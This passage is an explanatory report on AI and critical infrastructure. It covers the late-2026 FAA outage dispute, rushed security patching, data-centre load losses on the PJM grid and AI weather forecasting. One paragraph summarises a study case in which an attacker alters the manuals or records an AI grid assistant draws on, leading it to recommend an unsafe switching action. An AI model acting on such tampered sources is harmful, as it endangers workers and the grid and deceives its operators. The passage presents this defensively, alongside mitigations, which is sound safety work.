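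*Multicasting* increases the load because a device sends one message and the network copies it to every device in a group. In a group of 100 devices, 250 messages a second become 25,000 deliveries a second.

A flood of messages can also generate more messages, because a device that gets no reply usually tries again, and a device that receives a multicast message may pass it on. Suppose each message leads to an average of *r* more. If *r* is below 1, the surge dies out, and the total number of messages is the starting number divided by 1 − *r*. A thousand messages grow to 2,000 in total when *r* is 0.5, and to 10,000 when it is 0.9. But if *r* is 1.1, each round is 10% larger than the last, and a thousand messages become about 117,000 in the fiftieth round after the start. A small change at one site can therefore have almost no effect for weeks and then overwhelm the network when some other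 change pushes *r* above 1. Turning off a function that sends copies can bring *r* back below 1, even if nobody knows what started the surge.

Networks with two routes between the same places are especially prone to this, because copies can travel out along one route and back along the other. Engineers normally prevent such loops by keeping one route inactive. A loop would fit Bedford's description of a cascade on a backup line, but it is only a possibility. Hanson points out that L3Harris did not explain why the flood reached centres across the country.

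### Where the accounts differ

Juniper Networks, owned by Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), made the device at El Dorado. In late November, HPE's chief executive, Antonio Neri, gave a third account, which Ryan (2026) summarises in *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage*.

| Who | What went wrong | Who would have to change something |
|---|---|---|
| FAA | A technician forced through an installation on a flawed fibre line | L3Harris |
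| L3Harris | Two types of router were incompatible, and the change to fibre made it worse | A router manufacturer, which it has asked for new software |
| HPE | L3Harris had switched on a multicasting feature that the device didn't need | L3Harris |

The FAA and L3Harris call the device a router, but Neri calls it a "circuit to packet" platform, which connects older telephone-style lines to a modern network. HPE also says it does not make the router that has yet to receive new software, according to Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*.

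All three accounts could be true. A poor fibre connection could have made the device keep trying to connect, the multicasting feature could have spread the attempts, and another manufacturer's router could have handled them badly. But each company says someone else should make the main repair, and the remedies differ. Better installation checks could keep technicians from forcing through bad installations, but faulty software would have to be fixed separately.

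The FAA has an interest in the answer too. Marsh (2026), in *Sources dispute FAA's account of oversight before nationwide ground stop*, reported that sources disputed the agency's account of how it had supervised the work. Duffy also cited the failure in requesting $50 billion to replace old equipment, nearly double his earlier figure. He had some evidence, since older equipment struggled that Friday while newer digital equipment kept working. But a new device set off the flood, during work that Bedford described as routine maintenance, separate from the larger modernisation programme (AirNav Radar's *FAA Investigates Arkansas and Texas Sites After Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026)). Duffy later told senators that inadequate monitoring of the network had contributed, according to Airways Magazine's *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop*. Better monitoring and a rule against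 forcing installations through would cost far less than $50 billion.

### What cleared SMART

On the night of the failure, Duffy said there was "no possible way" that SMART could have been responsible, because it has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the systems that show controllers where aircraft are. This is good evidence that SMART did not corrupt what controllers saw on their screens. It is weaker evidence that SMART did not cause a network failure, because two systems that never exchange data can still compete for the same lines. Only somebody with a map of the FAA's network could check whether SMART shared any lines with those systems.

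The symptoms also suggested that SMART was not the cause. Controllers reported losing radio frequencies and the automation that hands aircraft from one centre to the next. Bad advice from a planning tool would more likely have sent too many aircraft into the same airspace without affecting the radios.

The best evidence was that the network recovered after L3Harris isolated El Dorado and Amarillo, without requiring any change to SMART. Bedford's later account of the installation explained why the trouble had started that afternoon and not on 10 November, when SMART went national.

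L3Harris and the FAA held nearly all of this evidence, including the traffic records and the routers. Air Space Intelligence, which also denied any link, knew the most about its own software. Passengers and airlines had to trust organisations that might have been at fault. The officials turned out to be right about SMART, but on Friday night they spoke with more confidence than the evidence available to outsiders could support. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin was more careful, saying that investigators had found no sign of AI interference but were still looking.

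### The other outages of that fortnight

Around the time of the flight stoppage, outages also hit Microsoft, Apple, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency, whose internal classified network went down (Barmann, *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages*, 2026). Government officials and the companies found no evidence that the outages shared a cause or came from a cyberattack (Associated Press, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, 2026).

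AI may have contributed to some of the outages without malfunctioning. AI systems have become very good at finding security flaws in old software, and organisations have been hurrying to install fixes, or *patches*, before attackers can use the flaws. Hurried changes sometimes break a working system. The Associated Press reported that the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA outage to such patching. The evidence about banks is less direct. *Trust, but prepare* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) cites another outlet's report that bank executives and NSA officials had told lawmakers that rushed patches contributed to some of the outages.

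Barmann goes further and suggests that all the outages except the FAA's seem to fit this pattern. Microsoft's case doesn't clearly support him. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said AI tools were finding flaws at a "breakneck" speed and that the company felt forced to release fixes at once, with less testing than before. But he blamed the outage on a "perfect storm" of events that set off a hidden bug, which leaves open whether a rushed patch was one of them.

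### Why so many organisations patch at once

Thousands of organisations may use the same piece of software, so one newly discovered flaw can give all of them urgent work. Publishing the patch adds to the urgency, because attackers can compare the old and new versions and work out how to attack anyone who hasn't updated. AI speeds up this step as well as the original discovery. VandeHei and Allen report that in November Google identified, for the first time, attackers using AI to find weaknesses and launch attacks with no person involved.

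Each organisation then has to decide how long to test a patch before installing it. Suppose a week of testing lowers the chance that the patch causes an outage from 2% to 1%, and a successful attack would do ten times as much damage as an outage. Waiting makes sense only if the chance of a successful attack that week is below 0.1%. Most organisations can wait if attackers need months to exploit a flaw, but many have to install the patch sooner if attackers need only a day.

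The number of patches also matters. An organisation that installs five carefully tested patches in a month, each with a 1% chance of causing an outage, has about a 5% chance of at least one outage. If it installs 50 with little testing, each with a 2% chance, that rises to about 64%. Its customers are also more likely to notice an outage. Barmann reports that companies used to leave patching until Saturday or Sunday night but now do more of it midweek.

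*Coordinated disclosure* is the main way of keeping this work in order. It usually goes as follows.

1. Whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately.
2. The maker confirms the flaw and writes a patch. The finder normally sets a deadline so that the maker can't ignore the problem. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws, usually allows 90 days.
3. The maker releases the patch, and the maker or the finder publishes a description of the flaw.
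4. Users install the patch, ideally before attackers have learned to exploit the flaw.

In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the internet's domain name system that affected many companies' software. The companies prepared patches in secret for months and released them together on 8 July. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to publish guesses about the details until August, but they leaked after 13 days. Careful users still had time to patch before the leak, and no company had exposed another's customers by releasing its patch early.

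Shared catalogues help with the queue of patches. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, which began in 1999, gives each publicly known flaw a number, so that a hospital, its software supplier and a government agency know they mean the same one. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps a much shorter list of flaws that attackers are already using, and sets deadlines for federal civilian agencies to fix them. A hospital with 200 patches waiting could install the five that fix flaws on the shorter list tonight and test the other 195 properly. The shorter list can't help with flaws that nobody has yet been seen exploiting, and it becomes less useful as the time between discovery and attack shrinks.

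These arrangements rely on people to confirm and rank flaws and write patches, and AI can produce reports faster than people can deal with them. The main list of known flaws gained about 40,000 entries in 2024, before the latest AI models, and the US agency that adds severity ratings and other details had already fallen far behind. AI can also help with sorting and patching, but somebody still has to check whether a patch works on a particular hospital's computers, which may run a combination of old and new software that exists nowhere else.

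Coordinated disclosure can also lead to a common-cause failure if everyone receives a faulty patch on the same day and installs it immediately. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and grounded thousands of flights. Suppliers can limit the damage by updating a small share of machines first, and the rest a few hours later if nothing breaks. Customers would prefer not to be in the early group, which is another coordination problem, but a supplier can solve it by choosing the group at random.

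### Finding out whether AI caused a failure

Frequent changes also make failures harder to explain, because investigators usually begin by asking what changed just before the fault. If an organisation makes one important change a month, at a random time, the chance that an unrelated failure happens within three days after it is about 10%, so a change that recent is a useful clue. With ten changes a month, the chance that at least one falls in the three days before an unrelated failure is about 65%, and with 30 it is about 96%, so a recent change is a much weaker clue. If some of the changes involve AI, as at the FAA, people will suspect AI whether or not it had anything to do with the failure.

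"Caused by AI" can mean several things. An AI system could give a bad instruction that people or machines follow. An AI agent could make a faulty change to other software. Or AI could find a flaw, and people could break something while fixing it. If the director's explanation is right, the NSA outage happened in this third way, and examining an AI model would not have revealed a fault. Neither the FAA's nor L3Harris's explanation of the flight stoppage involves AI in any of these ways.

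Ruling AI out can take as much work as showing that it was responsible. An investigator needs a dated record of every change, a map of which systems share data or network lines, and records of what the AI recommended or did. For SMART, the investigator would also need to know which recommendations controllers followed. An operator can keep all these records before anything goes wrong, with little effort compared with reconstructing them afterwards.

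It matters who holds the records. After an air crash, independent investigators take charge of the wreckage under international rules. L3Harris, by contrast, took the El Dorado router to its own laboratory, although FAA investigators were also examining the equipment. In 2009, an FAA outage delayed 820 flights. The Transportation Department's inspector general, who had no contract to protect, traced it to a router that a technician from Harris, a forerunner of L3Harris, had misconfigured. The audit that House Democrats requested in October could provide a similar independent check on SMART. If auditors had already published a list of the systems and lines SMART uses, reporters could have checked Duffy's claim on the night he made it.

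## Power grids and AI data centres

US grid operators have also had to learn about hidden dependencies from failures. In July 2024, data centres in northern Virginia suddenly stopped drawing about 1,500 megawatts (MW) from the grid, and the operators had not known that so much demand could disappear at once. The data centres ran all kinds of computing, but AI is a large part of why demand from data centres is now growing so fast.

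Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) point out in *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that AI and infrastructure depend on each other. AI needs electricity, water and telecoms lines, and the companies that supply these increasingly use AI. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, including Virginia, already serves about 10,000 MW of large computing sites. It expects to add up to 30,000 MW more by 2030 (PJM, 2026). For comparison, its total demand on one July morning in 2026 was about 100,000 MW.

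A blackout could cut power to a data centre running an AI model that a utility needs to end the blackout. Data centres' batteries and diesel generators make this less likely. A utility could also run the model on its own machines or keep staff who can restore power without it.

### What AI does in grid operation

*The Invisible Backbone*, an August 2026 paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that energy companies use AI to predict equipment failures, detect unusual events and manage energy use. It cites a 2024 Department of Energy report that found the industry had long used machine learning to analyse data from sensors, meters and power plants. Generative AI has added uses in planning, permits, operations and security. The department's researchers warned that generative models can give varying answers unless users take precautions. Grid operators also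 use machine learning to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms.

Much of the automation that controls the grid from moment to moment is older and simpler than this. Protective relays follow fixed rules and disconnect a faulty line within a fraction of a second. Every few minutes, conventional optimisation software calculates how much each power plant should produce. Control room operators still decide whether to take a line out of service, cut off customers in an emergency or reconnect them after a blackout.

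AI mostly informs these decisions, although a bad forecast can leave too few plants ready to run. Pendleton and colleagues describe AI as becoming essential to managing the grid, but a list of uses is not enough to show this. An operator that lost its AI forecast for a day could fall back on older statistical methods, though its forecasts would be somewhat less accurate.

### Six dips in 82 seconds

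The Virginia failure began at about 7 pm on 10 July 2024. *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a review by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), reconstructs what happened.

1. A lightning arrester, which protects equipment from surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a short circuit. Relays disconnected the line after 42 milliseconds, as they should.
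2. Equipment at each end tried to reconnect the line automatically, because many short circuits clear by themselves. This one was permanent, so every attempt caused another fault. Each end made three attempts, the first of them simultaneously, which brought the total to six faults in 82 seconds.
3. Each fault lasted less than a tenth of a second but cut the voltage nearby to between 25% and 40% of normal. Data centres switched to backup power to protect their computers.
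4. Many of the data centres also counted the dips. A typical setting moves a site to backup power after three dips in a minute and keeps it there until somebody switches it back by hand. About 1,260 MW left the grid at the third dip and stayed off for hours.

At sites without a counter, ordinary battery systems return to the grid by themselves once the voltage recovers. Other systems use a flywheel to supply power while a diesel engine starts, and staff typically have to switch these systems back to the grid by hand. In a NERC presentation, Bauer (2025) called the counting rule "3 strikes you're out".

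The timing of the reconnection attempts mattered as much as the counters. The table shows what counters at the typical setting would register for the six dips, and what they would have registered if the last four dips had come 45 seconds later.

| Dip | Seconds after the first | Dips in the past minute | Dips in the past minute with the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
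| 3 | 15.9 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 21.3 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 76.2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 81.7 | 2 | 2 |

With the delay, the count never reaches three, so most of the 1,260 MW would probably have stayed on the grid. The drawback would have been a slightly longer wait whenever a later attempt succeeded. NERC now advises grid companies to consider data centres when they set these timings, but engineers can do so only if somebody has told them about the counters.

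### How far frequency and voltage moved

The US grid runs at 60 hertz, meaning that its alternating current completes 60 cycles a second. When demand disappears, generators briefly produce more power than customers use. They speed up, and the frequency rises until their controls reduce output. A rough formula for the rise is

Δ*f* = Δ*P* / *R*

where Δ*f* is the rise in hertz, Δ*P* is the lost demand in MW, and *R* is the system's *frequency response*, the number of MW it takes to move the frequency by one hertz.

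In Virginia the frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and returned to 60 in about four minutes. If it started at exactly 60, *R* was about 1,500 / 0.047, or 32,000 MW per hertz. If the peak came only from the 1,260 MW that left the grid together, *R* was about 27,000. *R* is this large because Virginia belongs to a grid that covers most of the eastern half of the country. The same loss would cause a much bigger rise in Texas, which has its own smaller grid.

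With these two values, a sudden loss of 3,800 MW of demand would raise the frequency by 0.12 to 0.14 hertz, and a loss of all 10,000 MW used by PJM's large computing sites would raise it by 0.31 to 0.37 hertz. NERC's rules generally require conventional generators in the East to stay connected below 60.5 hertz. The frequency would reach that level after a sudden loss of roughly 13,500 to 16,000 MW, which is more than PJM's large computing sites use today but less than half of what they could use by 2030.

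The formula probably understates the risk on a mild spring night. POWER Magazine notes that generators already at their minimum output can't reduce it further. PJM (2026) also reports that data centres' nearly constant demand makes spring and autumn harder to manage, because demand no longer falls as much in the seasons when companies usually take plants and lines out of service for maintenance. But a single fault lowers voltage only in the surrounding area, so a loss of 15,000 MW would require far more data centres near one fault than there were in 2024.

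Voltage rises too, because less power is flowing through the lines. In Virginia it reached 7% above its nominal level. To bring it down, operators switched off capacitor banks, which support the voltage when demand is heavy. NERC concluded that neither the frequency nor the voltage had reached a dangerous level.

### Why the operators could not foresee it

Grid planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station, but not for the loss of this much demand. The settings that mattered were inside customers' buildings, some chosen by equipment vendors and others by data centre owners. NERC learned about the counters by talking to the owners afterwards.

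Data centre owners had little reason to raise the subject themselves. As POWER Magazine points out, data centres don't record a successful switch to backup power as a problem. The computers keep running and customers notice nothing.

Each owner's choice was also harmless by itself. If a single 60 MW site leaves the eastern grid, the grid's frequency rises by about 0.002 hertz, which is too little to concern its operators. Twenty-five such sites leaving together would produce an event like the one in 2024. This coordination problem resembles that of the two firms without fallbacks, but here each site has a fallback, and the shared harm comes from all of them using it at the same moment.

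### A larger loss two years later

NERC published its explanation in January 2025. The following month, a similar event removed about 1,500 MW of demand in the same part of Virginia, and a much larger one followed on 22 July 2026. That morning a mechanical failure took out a 230-kilovolt line, and relays cleared the fault correctly. PJM reports that data centres using 2,970 MW then switched to backup power. This raised the grid voltage, which caused sites using another 1,099 MW to disconnect. Overall demand fell by about 3,800 MW, making this the largest such event PJM had experienced.

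Operators reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, well inside the 30 minutes that NERC's standard allows. The second wave is more worrying than the total load lost, because for every 100 MW that left the grid in the first wave, about 37 MW left in the second. The chain stopped there, but as with the flood of messages on the FAA's network, a small change, such as higher voltage before the fault or more sites with the same settings, could make it grow.

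Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, thought the data centres were too sensitive to voltage and disconnecting too early. He recalled that wind and solar farms had once caused the same problem, because the electronics connecting them to the grid also switched off during minor disturbances. PJM and its members agreed voluntary guidelines for those farms in 2019. Planners could have learned from that experience to ask how the next wave of equipment would react to a fault.

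### From an explanation to binding rules

By July 2026, grid companies had known the cause for 18 months, but no national reliability standard required data centres to change their settings. NERC writes the standards for the US grid, subject to approval by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Those standards applied to utilities and power producers, not to data centres. This has begun to change, but slowly, as the table shows.

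| Date | Step | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | NERC published its review of the Virginia event | Nobody |
| September 2025 | NERC sent a first alert with recommendations | Grid companies had to reply |
| May 2026 | NERC sent a stronger alert with seven "essential actions" | Grid companies had to reply |
| July 2026 | FERC set a deadline for the first standards | NERC, by 31 December |
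| October 2026 | The standards passed their final ballot | Nobody yet |
| November 2026 | NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC | Nobody until FERC approves them |

Replies to the first alert showed that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for large computing sites. The second alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), therefore set out in detail what grid companies should ask each site, including how its backup power works, how quickly its demand can change, when it will reconnect and what it does. They should study a site again if, for example, it switches from cryptocurrency mining to AI training. Other actions include installing fault recorders and giving control rooms a way to contact the data centres.

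The alert set no penalty for ignoring this advice. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) later described the seven actions as ones that companies "must implement", but the alert had said they were not mandatory. In FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026), issued six days before the largest loss, the commission asked for more certainty than voluntary timelines could provide.

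The first standards cover data for modelling each site, communications with grid operators, and the coordination and monitoring of protective equipment (NERC, 2026). Walton (2026) reported in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that they would apply to computing sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more. NERC's draft criteria for registering data centres, as of May, started at 20 MW and 60 kilovolts. The higher threshold spares owners of smaller sites some work, but fifty 40 MW sites with the same protection settings could still disconnect together, removing 2,000 MW of demand from the grid.

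The first standards also leave out *ride-through*, the requirement that equipment stay connected during brief disturbances. PJM expects NERC to add it in 2027. In the meantime, PJM has asked FERC to approve its own ride-through rules, which would take effect on 16 January 2027 and give existing sites a year to comply. PJM says the rules would have reduced the effects of the July event if data centres had followed them. That is plausible, because the fault was ordinary and the grid's own equipment handled it correctly.

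FERC may not approve everything PJM wants. In October it rejected most of a different PJM plan, which would have cut power to large customers that lacked matching new generation. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* that the commission found the plan intruded on the states' powers and appeared discriminatory. Ride-through rules are closer to FERC's established work on reliability, so they may have a better chance of approval.

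### Mapping the dependence

Under NERC's standards, grid operators would learn more about data centres, but a hospital would not learn which data centre runs its AI, and a government would not learn how many hospitals use the same one. Three proposals since 2024 address parts of this wider problem.

The earliest proposal came from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of outside experts who advised President Biden. Its February 2024 report on cyber-physical resilience proposed a National Critical Infrastructure Observatory to map how the country's essential systems depend on one another, so that the government could find weak points before its adversaries did. The Virginia event shows how detailed such a map would have to be. A map of power lines and data centres would have shown that many sites were close to one line, but not that they would all disconnect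 from the grid after three voltage dips. Officials would also need a record of the data centres' protective settings, and would have to keep it up to date.

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the president to designate AI as a *critical infrastructure* sector, the status that energy, water and communications already have. The government would then name a lead agency, define which organisations belong to the sector and set up ways to share information about threats. The group's definition covers model developers, data centres, chipmakers and the services that deliver AI to customers. It applies a four-part test developed by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

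- The sector provides common functions to the economy, government or society.
- Disrupting it would do severe damage to security, the economy, health or safety.
- Existing rules and institutions don't manage the risks well enough.
- The sector would benefit from the coordination that designation brings.

AI seems to pass the first part. The evidence on the second is weaker, because much of it shows that agencies and companies use AI, not what would happen if the AI stopped working. On the third, NERC is already dealing with data centres' effects on the grid, so the gap is wider for models than for electricity. The paper makes a better case about models, since a handful of companies build the ones that many sectors depend on, and a flaw in one could spread to everything built on it.

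The fourth part depends on whether designation would produce useful information, and critics can reasonably object that it might only produce more forms. NERC asked grid companies 33 questions in its second alert, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026), but the people who knew the settings worked for data centres. Replies to the first alert did show that grid companies were unprepared, and NERC used this to justify stronger action. Questions helped when they led to a specific decision, so a designated AI sector could start with a few that would lead to one, such as which customers share a data centre and how long each could operate without it.

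Designation alone doesn't force companies to answer, so Americans for Responsible Innovation also wants Congress to let the executive branch set security baselines. NERC is taking a similar step for electricity by creating two new categories of registered company for the owners and operators of computing sites (NERC, 2026). Registration would make reliability standards enforceable against these companies, which control the settings.

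In the Carnegie study, Pendleton and colleagues argue that governments and companies should apply established methods for making technology resilient while the AI build-out is still under way, before changes become too expensive. They point out that utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. PJM's experience supports their argument. PJM can require new data centres to prove before they open that they will stay connected, but it has to give existing sites a year to comply.

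Some owners and officials will object that secrecy about sites and loads protects against attack. Someone who knew the settings and the layout of the lines could try to cause three dips on purpose, and a complete national map would be especially attractive to spies. Following NERC's practice could limit the risk. Its review of the Virginia event explained the counters, the timings and the size of the loss, but did not name the line, the data centres or even the state. Engineers elsewhere could look for the same weakness without learning exactly where it was. Replies to NERC's alerts also reach FERC in anonymised form. Detailed settings could stay with each regional grid operator, which needs them every day, while a national observatory held only the connections between regions and sectors.

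### Limits on what AI may do

Better information would help grid companies decide how much authority to give AI. Researchers who study this question often recommend *bounded autonomy*, under which an AI system has limited authority and people can see what it does, reverse it, and take over manually if the system fails. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) proposes four levels of human oversight for infrastructure.

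| Level | What people do | Example on a power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Set safety limits in advance | Balancing demand within milliseconds |
| Human on the loop | Watch, and take over if necessary | Predicting which equipment needs maintenance |
| Human in the loop | Approve each action before it happens | Restoring service after an outage |
| Human in command | Set goals and limits | Managing a large blackout or cyberattack |

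The levels reflect how much time there is to act and how much harm a mistake would do. Nobody can approve an action that has to happen within milliseconds, so engineers must build the limits into the equipment. Restoring service takes longer, and switching on the wrong line can injure workers or cause another blackout. Sharma and Pursiainen reserve crises for people because AI learns from past data and may behave unpredictably in conditions unlike those in the data. They also acknowledge that stress and too much information impair people's judgement in a crisis, so human control doesn't guarantee a good decision.

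*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which human approval fails. A grid company uses an AI assistant that draws on manuals, maintenance records and advice from suppliers. An attacker alters one of these sources, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action that looks like normal procedure. A tired, rushed operator approves it. Thapa and colleagues recommend limiting what such an assistant can access and keeping a way to undo its changes. Grid companies could also test each proposed action in a conventional grid simulation that doesn't use the assistant's sources.

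The Virginia event is a test of these ideas, although NERC's account of it involves no AI decisions. The automatic switches had narrow authority, since each controlled only its own site, and staff could reverse their actions by hand. But the grid's operators could not see the switches, and nobody had limited how much demand could disconnect at once. A utility that gives AI control of thousands of batteries or thermostats could have the same problem, so it would need to limit their combined effect as well as each device.

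The manual fallback is the part most vulnerable to cost-cutting, as it was for the two rival firms. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace workers gradually and leave people fewer chances to intervene.

Suppose bringing a grid back into balance without AI takes 12 manual tasks of two minutes each. Three operators splitting them evenly finish in eight minutes, but one operator needs 24. Both times are within the 30 minutes NERC allows, so one operator would seem to be enough until a second line failed during those 24 minutes. Operators would also get little practice. If five crews share the shifts and AI fails seriously once a year, each crew handles a real failure about once every five years.

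US grid operators have more protection against this than most workers, because NERC requires people in key control-room jobs to be certified and to train for emergencies. These rules protect skills better than staffing levels, and even a well-trained operator can have too much to do. A utility could test whether it has enough staff with a timed simulator exercise in which the people normally on duty at 3 am lose the AI tools and then a second transmission line. If they fail, the utility should not cut the night shift, however well the AI performs on ordinary days.

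## AI in worldwide weather forecasting

Weather forecasters can check their AI's forecasts against the actual weather a few days later, whereas a utility has to stage an exercise to learn how its night shift would cope without AI. Forecasting is also the nearest thing yet to AI in planetary infrastructure. Airlines, farmers, grid companies and emergency services in nearly every country depend on forecasts, and AI models now produce some of the best ones. The institutions that organise the work are decades older than these models.

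### How countries share observations

Next week's weather in Germany depends on today's weather over the Atlantic and North America, so no country can forecast far ahead from its own measurements alone. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states and territories, sets the rules for sharing these measurements. WMO says the free exchange of data has been its bedrock since it was founded more than 70 years ago.

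1. Stations, balloons, ships, aircraft and satellites take measurements. Balloons go up at the same two times of day worldwide, so that together they give a snapshot of the atmosphere.
2. National weather services send the measurements to one another in common formats.
3. A small number of global centres combine them into an estimate of the whole atmosphere and run a model forward from it.
4. National services turn the results into local forecasts and warnings.

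Under the data policy that WMO members approved in 2021, they must exchange "core" data and should exchange "recommended" data, as WMO explains. The related Global Basic Observing Network sets a minimum of surface-based observations that every member supplies to the global models. In late November 2026, members agreed to tighten the standards and oversight of the exchange, according to WMO (2026). WMO cannot fine a country that falls short, so members' main reasons to comply are their reputation and the wish to keep receiving everyone else's data.

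*TIGGE at 20* (ECMWF, 2026) describes a shared archive of forecasts from 13 centres that run global models. One is the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which European states fund jointly. India has two, and the United States, Canada, Brazil, the UK, France, Germany, China, South Korea, Japan and Australia have one each. Most other countries build their forecasts on the output of centres like these.

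### How an AI model makes a forecast

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes and solves equations for how air, heat and moisture move between them. An AI model instead learns from past weather, usually from ERA5. ERA5 is a *reanalysis*, a reconstruction that ECMWF made by running one physics-based model over decades of old observations. It fills in the places and times where nobody was measuring.

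During training, the model receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts the state six hours later. The training software repeatedly compares these predictions with ERA5 and adjusts the model to reduce the error, typically using data from 1979 to 2017. To make a forecast, the model starts from today's atmosphere, predicts six hours ahead, and uses that prediction as the next starting point. Forty such steps make a ten-day forecast, which takes minutes on a single graphics processor, according to Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*.

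Small errors in a forecast's starting state matter because each step builds on the last. If an error grew by 5% a step, it would be seven times as large after 40 steps. Most AI models still get their starting state, called the *analysis*, from a physics-based system. ECMWF's system combines new observations with its own latest short forecast and gives more weight to whichever is more reliable. Suppose the short forecast for a town is 18°C with a typical error of 1 degree, and a thermometer reads 20°C with a typical error of 2 degrees. Weighting each value by 1 divided by its squared error gives the forecast four times the weight of the thermometer reading, so the best estimate is (4 × 18 + 20) / 5, or 18.4°C. The real calculation does this for millions of values at once and checks that they are physically consistent.

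This dependence is easy to overlook until the physics-based system changes. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports tests of ECMWF's AI model with the analysis from an upgraded physics-based system. Although the upgrade was an improvement, the AI model's errors in surface temperature rose by up to 20% because it had learned from the old analysis. ECMWF runs both systems, so it was able to retrain the AI model and release both upgrades together. A company or a weather service elsewhere that feeds ECMWF's analysis into its own AI model would need advance warning of such a change, as a bank would if a developer were about to update the bank's fraud model.

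ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype at the centre that forecasts directly from observations, without the analysis. It processes the latest 30 hours of observations in five six-hour windows. Two versions have been running daily, though they use only some of the available observations and have to cope with late, missing and faulty data. If the method succeeds, AI forecasts would no longer need a physics-based model to start, but they would need observations just as much.

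### From experiment to daily use

On 25 February 2025 ECMWF began running its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) every day alongside its physics-based model. AIFS outperformed physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20%, and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast (ECMWF (2025)). That July ECMWF added an AI *ensemble*, a set of 51 slightly different forecasts that shows the range of possible weather.

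The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) followed in December 2025 with three systems: a single AI forecast, an AI ensemble, and a hybrid that pools the AI ensemble with the agency's physics-based one. In early results, the AI ensemble's forecasts stayed useful 18 to 24 hours longer than the physics-based ensemble's. The hybrid consistently beat both, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). A 16-day run of the single AI forecast takes about 40 minutes and 0.3% of the computing that its physics-based counterpart needs. According to TechSpot, the energy savings exclude the energy used in training.

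The upgraded AIFS went live on 12 May 2026 and also predicts waves and snow cover. On 4 December, ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) announced experimental AI forecasts up to six weeks ahead. In late 2026, AI models are part of daily operations on both sides of the Atlantic, and both agencies still run their physics-based models.

### How anyone can check a forecast

Forecasters compare models with a *skill score*, which measures a model against a simpler or older forecast:

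skill = 1 − (model's mean squared error / reference's mean squared error)

A perfect model scores 1, a model as accurate as the reference scores 0, and a less accurate one scores below 0. In this invented example, the reference is 25°C, the long-term average for the time of year.

| Day | Observed | Model's forecast | Model's squared error | Reference's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24°C | 25°C | 1 | 1 |
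| 2 | 27°C | 26°C | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 31°C | 29°C | 4 | 36 |
| 4 | 29°C | 28°C | 1 | 16 |
| 5 | 22°C | 23°C | 1 | 9 |
| Mean | | | 1.6 | 13.2 |

With a mean squared error of 1.6 for the forecasts and 13.2 for the reference, the skill score is 1 − 1.6 / 13.2, or about 0.88. Measured against a good rival model with a mean squared error of 2, the same forecasts would score only 0.2, so a skill score means little without its reference. Half of the model's squared error comes from the hottest day, but a model that does badly only on very rare days can still have a very low average error.

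The formula also applies to published results. Clare and colleagues found that the new AIFS reduced errors in wave height by around 10% compared with ECMWF's physics-based model. The error ratio is therefore about 0.9, so the skill is about 1 − 0.9², or 0.19.

A common measure for forecasts that give probabilities is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of a 30% chance of record heat scores 0.49 if the record is broken and 0.09 if it isn't. Forecasters also check *calibration*, meaning whether events that a model gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time.

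Anyone with the technical skill can run these checks. The 13-centre archive has kept forecasts since 2006, and another public archive, WeatherBench 2, holds AI and physics-based forecasts on the same grids. ECMWF publishes the AIFS code and the trained model. ECMWF's *AI Weather Quest* (2026) is a ranked public competition for AI forecasts several weeks ahead. One side-by-side comparison ended in May 2026, when ECMWF stopped running outside AI models, including Google's GraphCast, alongside its own (ECMWF). Others can still run the open models, but must now arrange it themselves.

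### The dispute over record-breaking weather

A model's average accuracy is a poor guide to its performance on the days when forecasts save most lives. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (April 2026), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues compared ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast with the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi on weather more extreme than anything in the AI models' training data for the same place and month. For 2020 alone, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each point on the map separately.

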